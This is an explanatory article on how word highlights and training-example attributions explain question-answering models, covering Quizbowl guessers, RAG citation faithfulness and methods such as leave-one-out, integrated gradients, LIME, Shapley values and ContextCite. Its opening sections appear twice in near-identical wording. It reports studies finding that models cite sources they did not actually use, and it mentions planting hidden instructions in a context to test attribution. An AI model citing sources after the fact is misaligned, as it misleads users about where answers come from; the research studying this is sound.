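# Word highlights and training examples as explanations of question-answering models, and their known flaws

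## Question-answering models and the two kinds of explanation

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Many such programs return only the answer, sometimes with a confidence score. A user who wants to know where the answer came from can get two kinds of explanation. The first highlights the words of the input that counted most towards the answer. The highlights are based on input attribution, a calculation that scores each word or passage by its contribution. The second shows the user examples from the model's training data that supposedly influenced the answer. The calculation used to choose them is called training-example attribution.

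How much either explanation can tell a user depends on how the model arrives at an answer in the first place.

### Guessers, readers and language models

A guesser picks its answer from a fixed list. The name comes from Quizbowl, a trivia game that researchers have used for years to study people and models working together. A moderator reads a question word by word to two teams, with clues that run from hard to easy. For example, one question on *The Magic Flute* opens with the role the librettist sang at the premiere and ends by asking for a Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". Any player may interrupt, or "buzz", as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses five and bars the player's team from trying again. In the full team game, a right answer also earns a three-part bonus question,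 which the team may discuss, with each part worth ten points.

Quizbowl answers are mostly well-known people, places, events and works, which *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) describes as a relatively closed set, so a model can choose its answer from a fixed list. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) uses a list of about 25,000 answers. Its guessers turn the words heard so far into a vector $x$ (a row of numbers), compare it with a vector $a_i$ for each answer using a similarity function $f(x, a_i)$, and return the answer with the highest score. In one version $f$ is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. In others a neural network learns the vectors. A separate program, the buzzer, decides when to interrupt the question.

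A reader model needs a passage as well as a question. It scores each word of the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the stretch with the best pair of scores, so its answer is always a quotation from the passage.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the question and the text so far, and it isn't limited to a list or a passage. Developers now often connect the model to a search tool and add the retrieved documents to its input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Models vary widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In conversations that users donated to the study,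 the share of prompts that led to a search has been rising, but only about 6% of ChatGPT's replies across the whole collection involved one. Many answers still come from the model's parameters alone, which are the numbers it learned in training.

### What the user needs to decide

A person who receives an answer from a model must decide whether to accept it. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. According to Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) in *What can AI do for me?*, explanations are meant to help with this decision in settings where a person has the last word. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) gives the same aim for explainable machine learning more generally.

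Players faced this decision in the Quizbowl tournaments that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*. On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on their own guess. They then saw the guesses of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and settled on a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players guessed nitrogen. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen with 87%. Going by confidence would have lost the team ten points, but the explanation for carbon contained an arithmetic error that anyone could check.

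So an explanation is useful to this user if it helps people accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones. A stricter standard is that people using the AI with explanations should also be more accurate than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tabulated earlier studies in which explanations raised the accuracy of the human-AI team, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

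Explanations are often judged by their plausibility and faithfulness instead of their usefulness. The usual definitions, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), come from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to evaluate faithfulness separately from plausibility, and to treat it as a matter of degree, since a counterexample can be found against almost any method. Nobody observes the model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, and that conclusions can change with the task and the model.

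An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have taken the answer from its parameters and then cited a document that agreed, and the output would look the same. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

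Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, later repeated the test with a smaller model and got lower figures. They copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then ran the model again. One answer had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the copying, the citation moved to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still in the input. Citations moved this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of cited claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier study used a much larger model and counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer, which they do most of the time even when nothing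 is planted. I would not read the newer percentages as the full share of unfaithful citations.

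## Question-answering models and the two kinds of explanation

A question-answering model is a program that takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Many return only the answer, or the answer and a confidence score. A user who wants to know where the answer came from can get two kinds of explanation. The first is a highlight, which marks the words of the input that counted most towards the answer. Highlights are based on input attribution, a calculation that scores each word or passage by its contribution. The second is a set of examples from the model's training data that supposedly influenced the answer, selected by a calculation called training-example attribution.

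How much either explanation can tell a user depends on how the model arrives at an answer in the first place.

### Guessers, readers and language models

A guesser picks its answer from a fixed list. The term comes from Quizbowl, a trivia game that researchers have used for years to study people and models working together. A moderator reads a question to two teams word by word, with clues that run from hard to easy. One question on *The Magic Flute* opens with the role the librettist played at the premiere and ends with the description of a Mozart opera "titled for an enchanted woodwind instrument". Any player may interrupt, or "buzz", as soon as they think they know the answer. A right answer earns ten points. A wrong answer before the end of the question loses five and bars the player's team from trying again. In the full team game, a right answer also earns a three-part bonus question,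 which the team may discuss, with ten points for each part.

Quizbowl answers are mostly well-known people, places, events and works. *Trick Me If You Can* (2018) describes them as a relatively closed set, so a model can choose from a fixed list. The guessers in *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) choose from about 25,000 answers. They turn the words heard so far into a vector $x$ (a row of numbers), hold a vector $a_i$ for each answer, and return the answer with the highest similarity $f(x, a_i)$. In one version, $f$ is BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. In others, a neural network learns the vectors. A separate program, the buzzer, decides when to interrupt the question.

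A reader needs both a question and a passage. It scores each word of the passage as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, then returns the stretch of text with the best pair of scores, so its answer is always a quotation from the passage.

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, conditioning each piece on the question and the text so far, and it isn't restricted to a list of answers or the words of a passage. Developers now often connect it to a search tool and add the retrieved documents to its input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Models differ greatly in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of them and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. In the conversations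 that users donated to the study, the share of prompts that led to a search has been rising, but only about 6% of ChatGPT's replies across the whole collection involved one. Many answers still come only from the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

### What the user needs to decide

Someone who receives an answer must accept or reject it. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, write that the purpose of explanations is to help with this choice in settings where a person makes the final decision. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) gives much the same purpose for explainable machine learning in general.

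Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had players make the decision in two Quizbowl tournaments. On bonus questions, the human players first agreed on a guess. They then saw the guesses of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and a written explanation, and settled on a final answer. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players guessed nitrogen, while one AI teammate offered carbon with 93% confidence and the other offered nitrogen with 87%. Choosing the more confident AI's answer would have lost the team ten points, but the explanation for carbon contained faulty arithmetic that a player could check.

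So an explanation is useful to this user if people who see it accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than they would without it. A stricter standard is that the person and the AI together should also be more accurate than the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tabulated earlier studies in which explanations raised the human-AI team's accuracy, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

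Researchers often measure plausibility and faithfulness instead. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the usual definitions, from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg: plausibility is "how convincing the interpretation is to humans", and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), recommends evaluating faithfulness separately from plausibility and treating it as a matter of degree, since critics can find a counterexample to almost any method. Nobody observes the model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, and the result can change with the task and the model.

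An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a retrieved document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have drawn the answer from its parameters and then cited whichever document agreed, and the output would look the same. The researchers therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

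A later repeat with a smaller model gave lower figures. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited, then ran the model again. One answer had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. In the second run, the citation moved to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still in the input. Citations moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The two studies are hard to compare, because the earlier one used a much larger model and counted only cases in which the planted words reappeared in the new answer, which they usually do even when nothing is planted. The newer percentages also don't include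 all unfaithful citations, because a citation that didn't move may still have been chosen after the answer.

The opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but not plausible, can occur with training examples. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, note that attribution methods can flag a training text as influential when its content has nothing to do with the question. If the score is right, the model would have answered differently without that text. A developer may want to know this, but a user who sees an irrelevant page learns nothing about whether to accept the answer.

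An explanation can be useful without being faithful. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres and the interface adds an astronomy page with the same figure, the user has good reason to accept the answer, even if that page was never in the model's training data or input. Worledge and colleagues call such a source corroborative, and they call a source that helped produce the answer contributive.

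An explanation can also convince people without improving their decisions. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) found in an experiment that highlights did not consistently reduce overreliance or underreliance and sometimes increased them. The 2026 tournaments suggest one reason. Quotations were among the best predictors of which explanations players followed, while the best predictors of a correct answer were coherent reasoning and a proper understanding of the question, as rated by a language model. Gor and colleagues found that only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence, was near the top of both lists.

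### The word-matching guesser

For their 2019 study Feng and Boyd-Graber deliberately chose a guesser whose grounds anyone can inspect. It held a collection of Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, each labelled with an answer. A search program compared the words of the new question with every stored document, and the guesser returned the label of the best match. In outline, the score of a document $d$ for a question $q$ is

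$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\,\in\, q\cap d} w(t,d),$$

where $t$ runs over the words that the two texts share, and the weight $w(t,d)$ is larger for words that are rare in the collection and frequent in the document.

One question asked for an essay that inspired Martin Luther King and Gandhi, and whose author had refused to pay a poll tax in support of the Mexican-American War. The guesser's evidence was a snippet about Henry David Thoreau, who owed six years of poll tax, would not pay because he opposed the war and slavery, and spent a night in jail. The interface marked "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" in both the snippet and the question. The question had not named Thoreau, but a player could identify him from the snippet and accept "Civil Disobedience". Three experts did so before the question was half over.

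Here the answer is actually based on the highlighted words and the document. Removing "poll tax" from the question lowers the document's score by exactly the weight of those words, and if the document is deleted, the guesser returns the label of the runner-up. The display marks words without showing the player how much each one weighs, and the snippet alone does not show how close the runner-up came. In the BM25 guesser that Rodriguez and colleagues built, all training questions with the same answer form one long document, so the answer is based on a group of questions rather than on any single example.

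The explanation lets the player compare the two texts and see whether they are about the same thing. It doesn't guarantee that the answer is right, because the guesser would match the same words if the question were about another tax refuser.

### Why a neural network offers no such reading

The simplest neural guesser that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, a deep averaging network, makes it possible to see where the exact reading disappears. Each of the $k$ words in the question has a vector $v_j$, and the network starts by averaging them:

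$$h_0=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} v_j .$$

Suppose it stopped there and scored each answer by multiplying this average with the answer's vector. The score would be $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j v_j\cdot a_i$, one term for each word, and an interface could print every word's share much as the word-matching guesser can. The real network goes on to pass the average through further layers,

$$h_{n}=\text{GELU}(W_n h_{n-1}+b_n),$$

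in which $W_n$ and $b_n$ are parameters and GELU is a curved function that presses most negative values close to zero. Because of the curve, the effect of one word depends on the others. "Relativity" might do a lot for the answer "Albert Einstein" on its own and very little when "special" and "general" are already there. Deleting the word from the full question then gives one number, adding it to an empty question gives another, and no fact about the network makes either of them the word's true share. With the word-matching guesser the two numbers agree. Newer networks are harder still, because they mix the word vectors with one another in layer after layer.

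These models keep no record of which training examples shaped an answer. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, in this case using about 96,000 questions. The trained model then answers from its parameters without looking up any stored question, so there is no matched document to show. We can still ask what the model would have answered if one example had been missing. Finding out directly would mean retraining the model without that example, which is impractical for every example behind every answer. Methods such as influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) describes it as the marginal effect of a training example on the model's error for a given test case. Nearest-neighbour retrieval, a substitute that needs less computation, looks for training examples whose internal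 representations resemble that of the question.

Feng and Boyd-Graber state that neural models have no canonical interpretation and that every explanation of one is an approximation. A highlight over a neural network's input is therefore an estimate, even though it can look identical to the one over the "Civil Disobedience" question. The training example displayed beneath it is also an approximate explanation.

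### Training examples, retrieved passages and prompt examples

The word-matching guesser's stored documents are both its training data and the collection it searches to answer a question. A language model with a search tool is trained on one collection and searches another, but a user may see text from either one under the heading "sources".

A training example changes the model's parameters during training and is no longer present when the model answers a question. *OLMoTrace* (2025) lets users see training documents that match a model's output word for word. Such a match shows that the text was in the training data, but not whether the model would have written something else without it. Worledge and colleagues therefore suggest combining an exact match with a high influence score as a test for memorization.

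A retrieved passage is part of the input, so anyone who can run the model can use ablation, which means removing or masking part of the input and measuring how the answer changes. Scoring passages is a form of input attribution, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) calls it context attribution, with either sentences or single tokens (words or fragments of words) as the units. The links listed under an answer cannot replace these scores, since Amani and colleagues traced a fair number of claims to search results that the model had received but did not cite.

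A prompt example is a worked question and answer that a developer or user places before the real question to show the model what to do. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a prompt whose examples include the reasoning behind each answer. Given such a prompt, the model also explains its own answer and is more often correct. Unlike a training example, a prompt example doesn't change the model's parameters, though the two are easy to confuse because both pair a question with a correct answer. Ablation works on a prompt example as it does on a retrieved passage.

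An answer is hardest to trace to the input or to training when both contain the same fact. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when the input text overlaps with what the model's parameters already hold. The Berlin citation is an example. The model may well answer "Berlin" without the document, and that would not show whether it used the document when it was present.

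## How word scores are computed

Input attribution divides a number among the input words, so a developer first has to pick a number to represent the model's answer, and this choice affects the highlights.

### The number that stands for the answer

A word's contribution can be measured on either the chosen answer's score or its probability, which the guesser computes from all the answers' scores. If the word "opera" adds two points to every answer's score, it contributes two points to the score of *The Magic Flute* but nothing to its probability, because the probability depends only on the differences between scores.

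For a reader model, the number being explained can be the sum of the answer's start and end scores. A developer can also explain each score separately, since a word may raise the start score without affecting the end score.

For a language model, the usual number is the log-probability of the answer $R$ that the model has already written, given the context $C$ and the question $Q$:

$$\log p(R\mid C,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(r_t\mid C,Q,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1}),$$

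where $r_1,\dots,r_\ell$ are the tokens of the answer. The answer stays fixed while the input changes. A score therefore shows how much less likely the old answer becomes without a word, but not which answer would replace it. To explain one sentence of a long answer, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, count only that sentence's tokens and leave the earlier part of the answer in place.

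Some companies sell access to a model's text but not to its probabilities. For this case, *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that has the model answer each altered input and measures how similar the new answer is to the original. The researchers recommend using log-probabilities when they are available. In their summarization tests, the best substitute was BERTScore, which compares two texts using the vectors a neural network assigns to their words.

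### Removing one word

Leave-one-out ablation is the simplest method. Remove word $i$, run the model again, and record how far the number falls:

$$\text{LOO}_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

A question of $k$ words takes $k+1$ runs, including one on the full question.

A small example brings out how this differs from the other methods. A question contains two clues, $a$ and $b$, and either one is enough for the answer. Write 1 for a clue that is present and 0 for one that is absent, and let the score be

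$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\,a+b).$$

The score is 1 with both clues present and stays 1 if either $a$ or $b$ alone is removed, so leave-one-out gives each clue an importance of 0. Quizbowl questions are often like this, because their four to five clues all point to the same answer.

The formula doesn't specify how to remove text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete it, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace it with something such as a mask symbol or words proposed by a language model. Most models were not trained on text altered in these ways, so part of the change in the score may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address this problem by training their model, Steerling-8B, to fill in masked positions. The model therefore has a trained representation of a position that carries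 no information, and masking a word gives it a familiar kind of input.

### Gradients and HotFlip

A gradient tells how fast the score changes as a word's vector $v_i$ moves a little in any direction. Multiplying it by the vector itself gives the score known as gradient times embedding:

$$\text{score}_i=v_i\cdot\nabla_{v_i}f(x).$$

One forward run and one backward run produce the gradients for all the words at once, however long the question is.

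HotFlip, a method from 2017, uses the same gradient to estimate what would happen if another word, with vector $u$, took the place of word $i$:

$$f(x_{i\to u})-f(x)\approx(u-v_i)\cdot\nabla_{v_i}f(x).$$

If $u$ is the zero vector, the right-hand side is gradient times embedding with a minus sign. Gradient times embedding therefore estimates a version of leave-one-out that sets the word's vector to zero instead of deleting the word. The estimate is exact when $f$ is linear in each word vector, as in the simplified averaging network from the previous section, which multiplies the average word vector by an answer vector $a_i$. There, the gradient for word $j$ is $a_i/k$, and the product $v_j\cdot a_i/k$ is exactly the word's share.

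In the two-clue example, the sum $a+b$ is 2 and the score has levelled off at 1. A slight decrease in either $a$ or $b$ doesn't change the score, so the gradient is 0 for both clues and HotFlip predicts no change for any replacement.

Leave-one-out also gave 0, but it can disagree with the gradient even when there is only one clue. Let the score be $\min(1,2a)$ with $a=1$. Removing the clue takes the score from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out gives the clue 1. The gradient is still 0, because the score doesn't start to fall until $a$ drops below one half. Probabilities in real networks level off similarly as they approach 1.

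*Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) used HotFlip for the highlights in its Quizbowl interface. The guesser was a neural network that updated its prediction after every four words, and the interface marked each word whose normalized score exceeded 0.15. If normalizing means scaling the scores to add up to one, no more than six words can pass that cutoff at a time. Speed matters in a live game. On a 100-word question, HotFlip needs 25 backward runs, one per update, while leave-one-out would need 4 extra runs at the first update, 8 at the next, and so on up to 100 at the last, or 1,300 in all.

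### Integrated gradients

A single gradient describes the model only at the full question. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from an uninformative input $x'$, called the baseline, to the real input $x$. For word $i$,

$$\text{IG}_i=(v_i-v_i')\cdot\int_0^1\nabla_{v_i}f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over $m$ points on the path. This takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, with $m$ typically between a few dozen and a few hundred.

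In the two-clue example, the path from zero runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the score is $\min(1,2\alpha)$. The gradient for each clue is 1 up to $\alpha=0.5$ and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5 over the path, and each clue gets 0.5. These values add up to 1, the difference between the scores of the full question and the baseline. With integrated gradients, the word scores add up to this difference for any model.

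The scores depend on the baseline. In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) applied the method to models that answered questions about images, tables and passages. Their baseline was an empty question with the image, table or passage unchanged, so the scores divided only the question's contribution among its words. On the image task, the researchers skipped every question for which the model gave the same answer to the empty question, since there was little contribution to divide.

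The researchers also checked the scores by changing the questions. A model correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on either side of a building were. Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores, and the answer stayed "very" when the researchers asked how *spherical* the bricks were. They then put empty phrases in front of the questions. Three phrases built from words with high scores, including "in not many words", together cut the model's accuracy from 61.1% to 19%. Three others, including "tell me", cut it only to 46.9%. The model is far out of date, but the comparison is a good test of the method because the scores helped predict which empty phrases would lower accuracy the most.

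### LIME and Shapley values

Gradients require access to the inside of the model. LIME needs only its outputs. The method removes random sets of words, runs the model on each altered question, and fits a linear formula to the results. Let $z_i=1$ if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\pi(z^{(j)})\left(f(z^{(j)})-b-w\cdot z^{(j)}\right)^2+\lambda R(w),$$

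where $\pi$ gives more weight to some altered questions than to others, usually those closer to the original, and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the weights small or few. The fitted weights are the word scores. By default $n$ is in the thousands, whatever the length of the text.

The two-clue question has only four versions. The version with neither clue scores 0, and the other three score 1. If all four count equally and there is no penalty, the weight of a clue is the average score with it minus the average score without it, which is $1-0.5=0.5$. But a LIME highlight also depends partly on $\pi$, a setting that the user never sees. If a version with one clue missing counts half as much as the original, and the version with both missing counts a tenth as much, the weight drops to 0.2. If LIME never removes both clues together, the weight drops to 0.

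Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The score of a word is the amount it adds to $f$ when it joins the words already present, averaged over every order in which the words could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\Big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the set of all $k$ words. In the example, whichever clue arrives first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each clue arrives first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

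The exact calculation needs the score of every possible subset of words. For 20 words that means about a million runs, so programs estimate the average from a sample. Local Shapley, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues adapted for language models, removes a word only together with some of its neighbours. The number of runs then grows in proportion to the length of the text. However, if the two clues are far apart, the method never removes both together, and each gets 0 again.

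### What the zeros and halves mean

Now change the example so that the model needs both clues, with $f(a,b)=ab$. The table gives the score of each clue under both versions.

| Method | Cost for $k$ words | Either clue is enough | Both clues are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $k+1$ runs | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times embedding; HotFlip with a zero vector | 1 forward and 1 backward run | 0 | 1 |
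| Integrated gradients from zero | $m$ forward and $m$ backward runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME with equal weights | $n$ runs, often thousands | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values, exact | $2^k$ runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Each of these numbers is correct for what its method measures. Leave-one-out measures how the output changes when one word is removed and the others stay, so if either clue is enough, each clue scores 0. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in a word's vector. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the full difference in output between an empty question and the complete one, which is 1 here, and by symmetry the two clues get equal shares. LIME's weights come from the linear model that best fits the outputs for many versions of the question with words removed.

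Two clues that score 0.5 each may be interchangeable, or the model may need both to reach its answer. A user who sees two equally bright words can't tell which. The leave-one-out row distinguishes these cases, but a leave-one-out highlight leaves two interchangeable clues blank, as if the model had used neither. If a model simply adds up the contributions of its words, all of these methods agree, which is why the problem did not arise with the word-matching guesser.

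### From words to passages

A language model with a search tool may answer from a context of several thousand words. Leave-one-out would require one run per word, and each run on a long context takes a lot of compute. Developers therefore usually score sentences, paragraphs or whole documents instead of individual words.

MExGen, the framework of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, starts with large units of text and splits only those that seem to matter. For an article of 50 sentences with 20 words each, scoring every word by leave-one-out takes 1,000 removals, while scoring the sentences first and then the words of the top two takes $50+40=90$. The shortcut can fail when two sentences state the same fact. As in the two-clue example, leave-one-out may give both sentences 0, and MExGen will then never score their words.

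MExGen can also use local Shapley or C-LIME, a form of LIME that needs less computation. C-LIME sets the number of runs in proportion to the number of units, for example ten runs per unit, and removes only a few units at a time. The researchers tested the methods on a reader-style task with questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. They removed the highest-scoring words, up to 20% of the text, and measured how far the log-probability of the answer fell. C-LIME scored 61.2 on this measure, local Shapley and leave-one-out both scored 59.9, and an existing Shapley program scored 59.4. For short paragraphs, the extra runs improved very little on leave-one-out. The gaps were wider in some of the summarization tests.

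Scores for larger units of text can also provide more information about the model. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used MExGen to explain three language models' answers to questions about a passage. A second language model then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the top-scoring sentence raised the share of exact predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, but naming the top-scoring word changed it by at most about one point in either direction. The predictor had the full passage in both cases, so naming the sentence only added an indication of which part the explained model had used for its answer.

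### A linear model of random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, applies LIME's idea to a context divided into $d$ sources, usually sentences. It works as follows.

1. Draw $n$ random vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ of zeros and ones, in which each source has an even chance of being kept.
2. For each vector, delete the sources marked 0 and compute the probability $f(v_j)$ that the model would still write its original answer.
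3. Convert each probability to log-odds, $g(v_j)=\log\frac{f(v_j)}{1-f(v_j)}$. A probability can't leave the range from 0 to 1, while a linear formula can, and log-odds have no such limits.
4. Fit a linear formula with LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero:

$$\hat w,\hat b=\arg\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j)-b-w\cdot v_j\big)^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i| .$$

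The weight $\hat w_i$ is the score of source $i$. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and ContextCite needed only 32 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer. Removing both lowered the log-odds by about as much as the sum of the drops from removing each one alone, so a linear formula fitted well.

Ordinary regression can't determine 98 weights from 32 measurements. LASSO can if only a few of the weights matter, and *Learning to Attribute with Attention* justifies using it on the grounds that a language model often relies on a small share of its sources. The scores depend heavily on this assumption in long conversations. *Tokengeist* (2026) ran ContextCite with 64 removals on conversations with a median of 77 sentences, and notes that the data alone can't determine the weights in that setting.

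ContextCite gives some credit to sources that repeat each other, because it sometimes removes all of them at once, but the credit shrinks quickly as the number of repeats grows. Suppose the answer stays the same as long as any one of $r$ equivalent passages remains. In an unpenalized fit to the 0-or-1 score, each passage gets a weight of $1/2^{\,r-1}$, the chance that the other $r-1$ are all missing. With two passages that is 0.5, as before, but with five it is only 0.06, while the Shapley value would be 0.2. Among 64 random removals, only about two would remove all five.

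### How well the scores predict a removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues proposed two tests. One removes the $k$ highest-scoring sources and measures the fall in the log-probability of the answer. The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), covers random removals. It adds up the scores $\tau_i$ of the sources that remain after each removal and checks whether the sums put the removals in the same order as the actual probabilities do:

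$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{f(v_j)\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \{\tau\cdot v_j\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On two question-answering sets and one summarization set, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradient size and text similarity. Attention weights, which a developer can read off from a single run, came close with one of the two language models and did poorly with the other.

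*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* repeated the tests with newer methods and models. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out with shortcuts such as reusing earlier computations and running a smaller model instead. TracLLM searches a long context for important parts and scores them by removing them. TokenShapley combines Shapley-style values with nearest-neighbour retrieval. The table shows their LDS on TyDi QA, whose contexts are whole Wikipedia articles, and on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

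| Method | Llama 3 8B, TyDi QA | Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | Qwen 3 32B, TyDi QA | Qwen 3 32B, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| AttriBoT | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| TracLLM | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| TokenShapley | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.11 |

ContextCite ranks first in every column, but the paper warns that the test favours it, since LDS measures almost exactly what ContextCite fits. Similarly, the test that measures the fall after removing the single top source favours leave-one-out. No method can score higher on that test than exact leave-one-out, because it tries removing every source. AttriBoT scored lower than ContextCite with Llama 3 8B on TyDi QA (38.9 against 64.2), so its shortcuts presumably missed the most important source fairly often. With Qwen 3 8B, it scored higher (99.8 against 61.7).

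The ranking changes when the measure is correct answers instead of probabilities. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions on computer security, each with six relevant segments of text. They measured how much of the context's benefit remained with only the top segments, and how much was lost without them. TracLLM did best in seven of nine settings. With Qwen 3 32B, its top three segments preserved the entire benefit, yet removing them eliminated only 44% of it. For ContextCite, the figures were 78% and 19%. These results show the two-clue problem in a real model, since the chosen segments were enough for the answer but the remaining ones could largely replace them.

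Redundancy also limits what removal can show about where a claim came from. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removal scores reveal a claim's origin, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leave-one-out reached between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite with 64 removals reached 0.51 on the one model tested. According to the paper, this is because a model can often produce the same fact from another passage or from memory, so removing a passage barely lowers the claim's probability, whether or not the model used it.

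Removal works much better when a single source is responsible for the response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in the context that changed the model's response, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

### Estimating every removal at once

The newest work tries to cut the cost of leave-one-out itself. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, begin by making removal gradual. Each of the $n$ pieces of context gets a dial $w_i$ between 0 and 1, and the model multiplies the attention it pays to that piece by $1-w_i$. At 0 the piece is fully present, and at 1 it is gone. If $\phi(w)$ is the log-probability of the answer and $e_i$ is the setting that turns off piece $i$ alone, then

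$$\phi(e_i)=\phi(0)+\frac{\partial\phi}{\partial w_i}(0)+\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2\phi}{\partial w_i^2}(0)+\cdots$$

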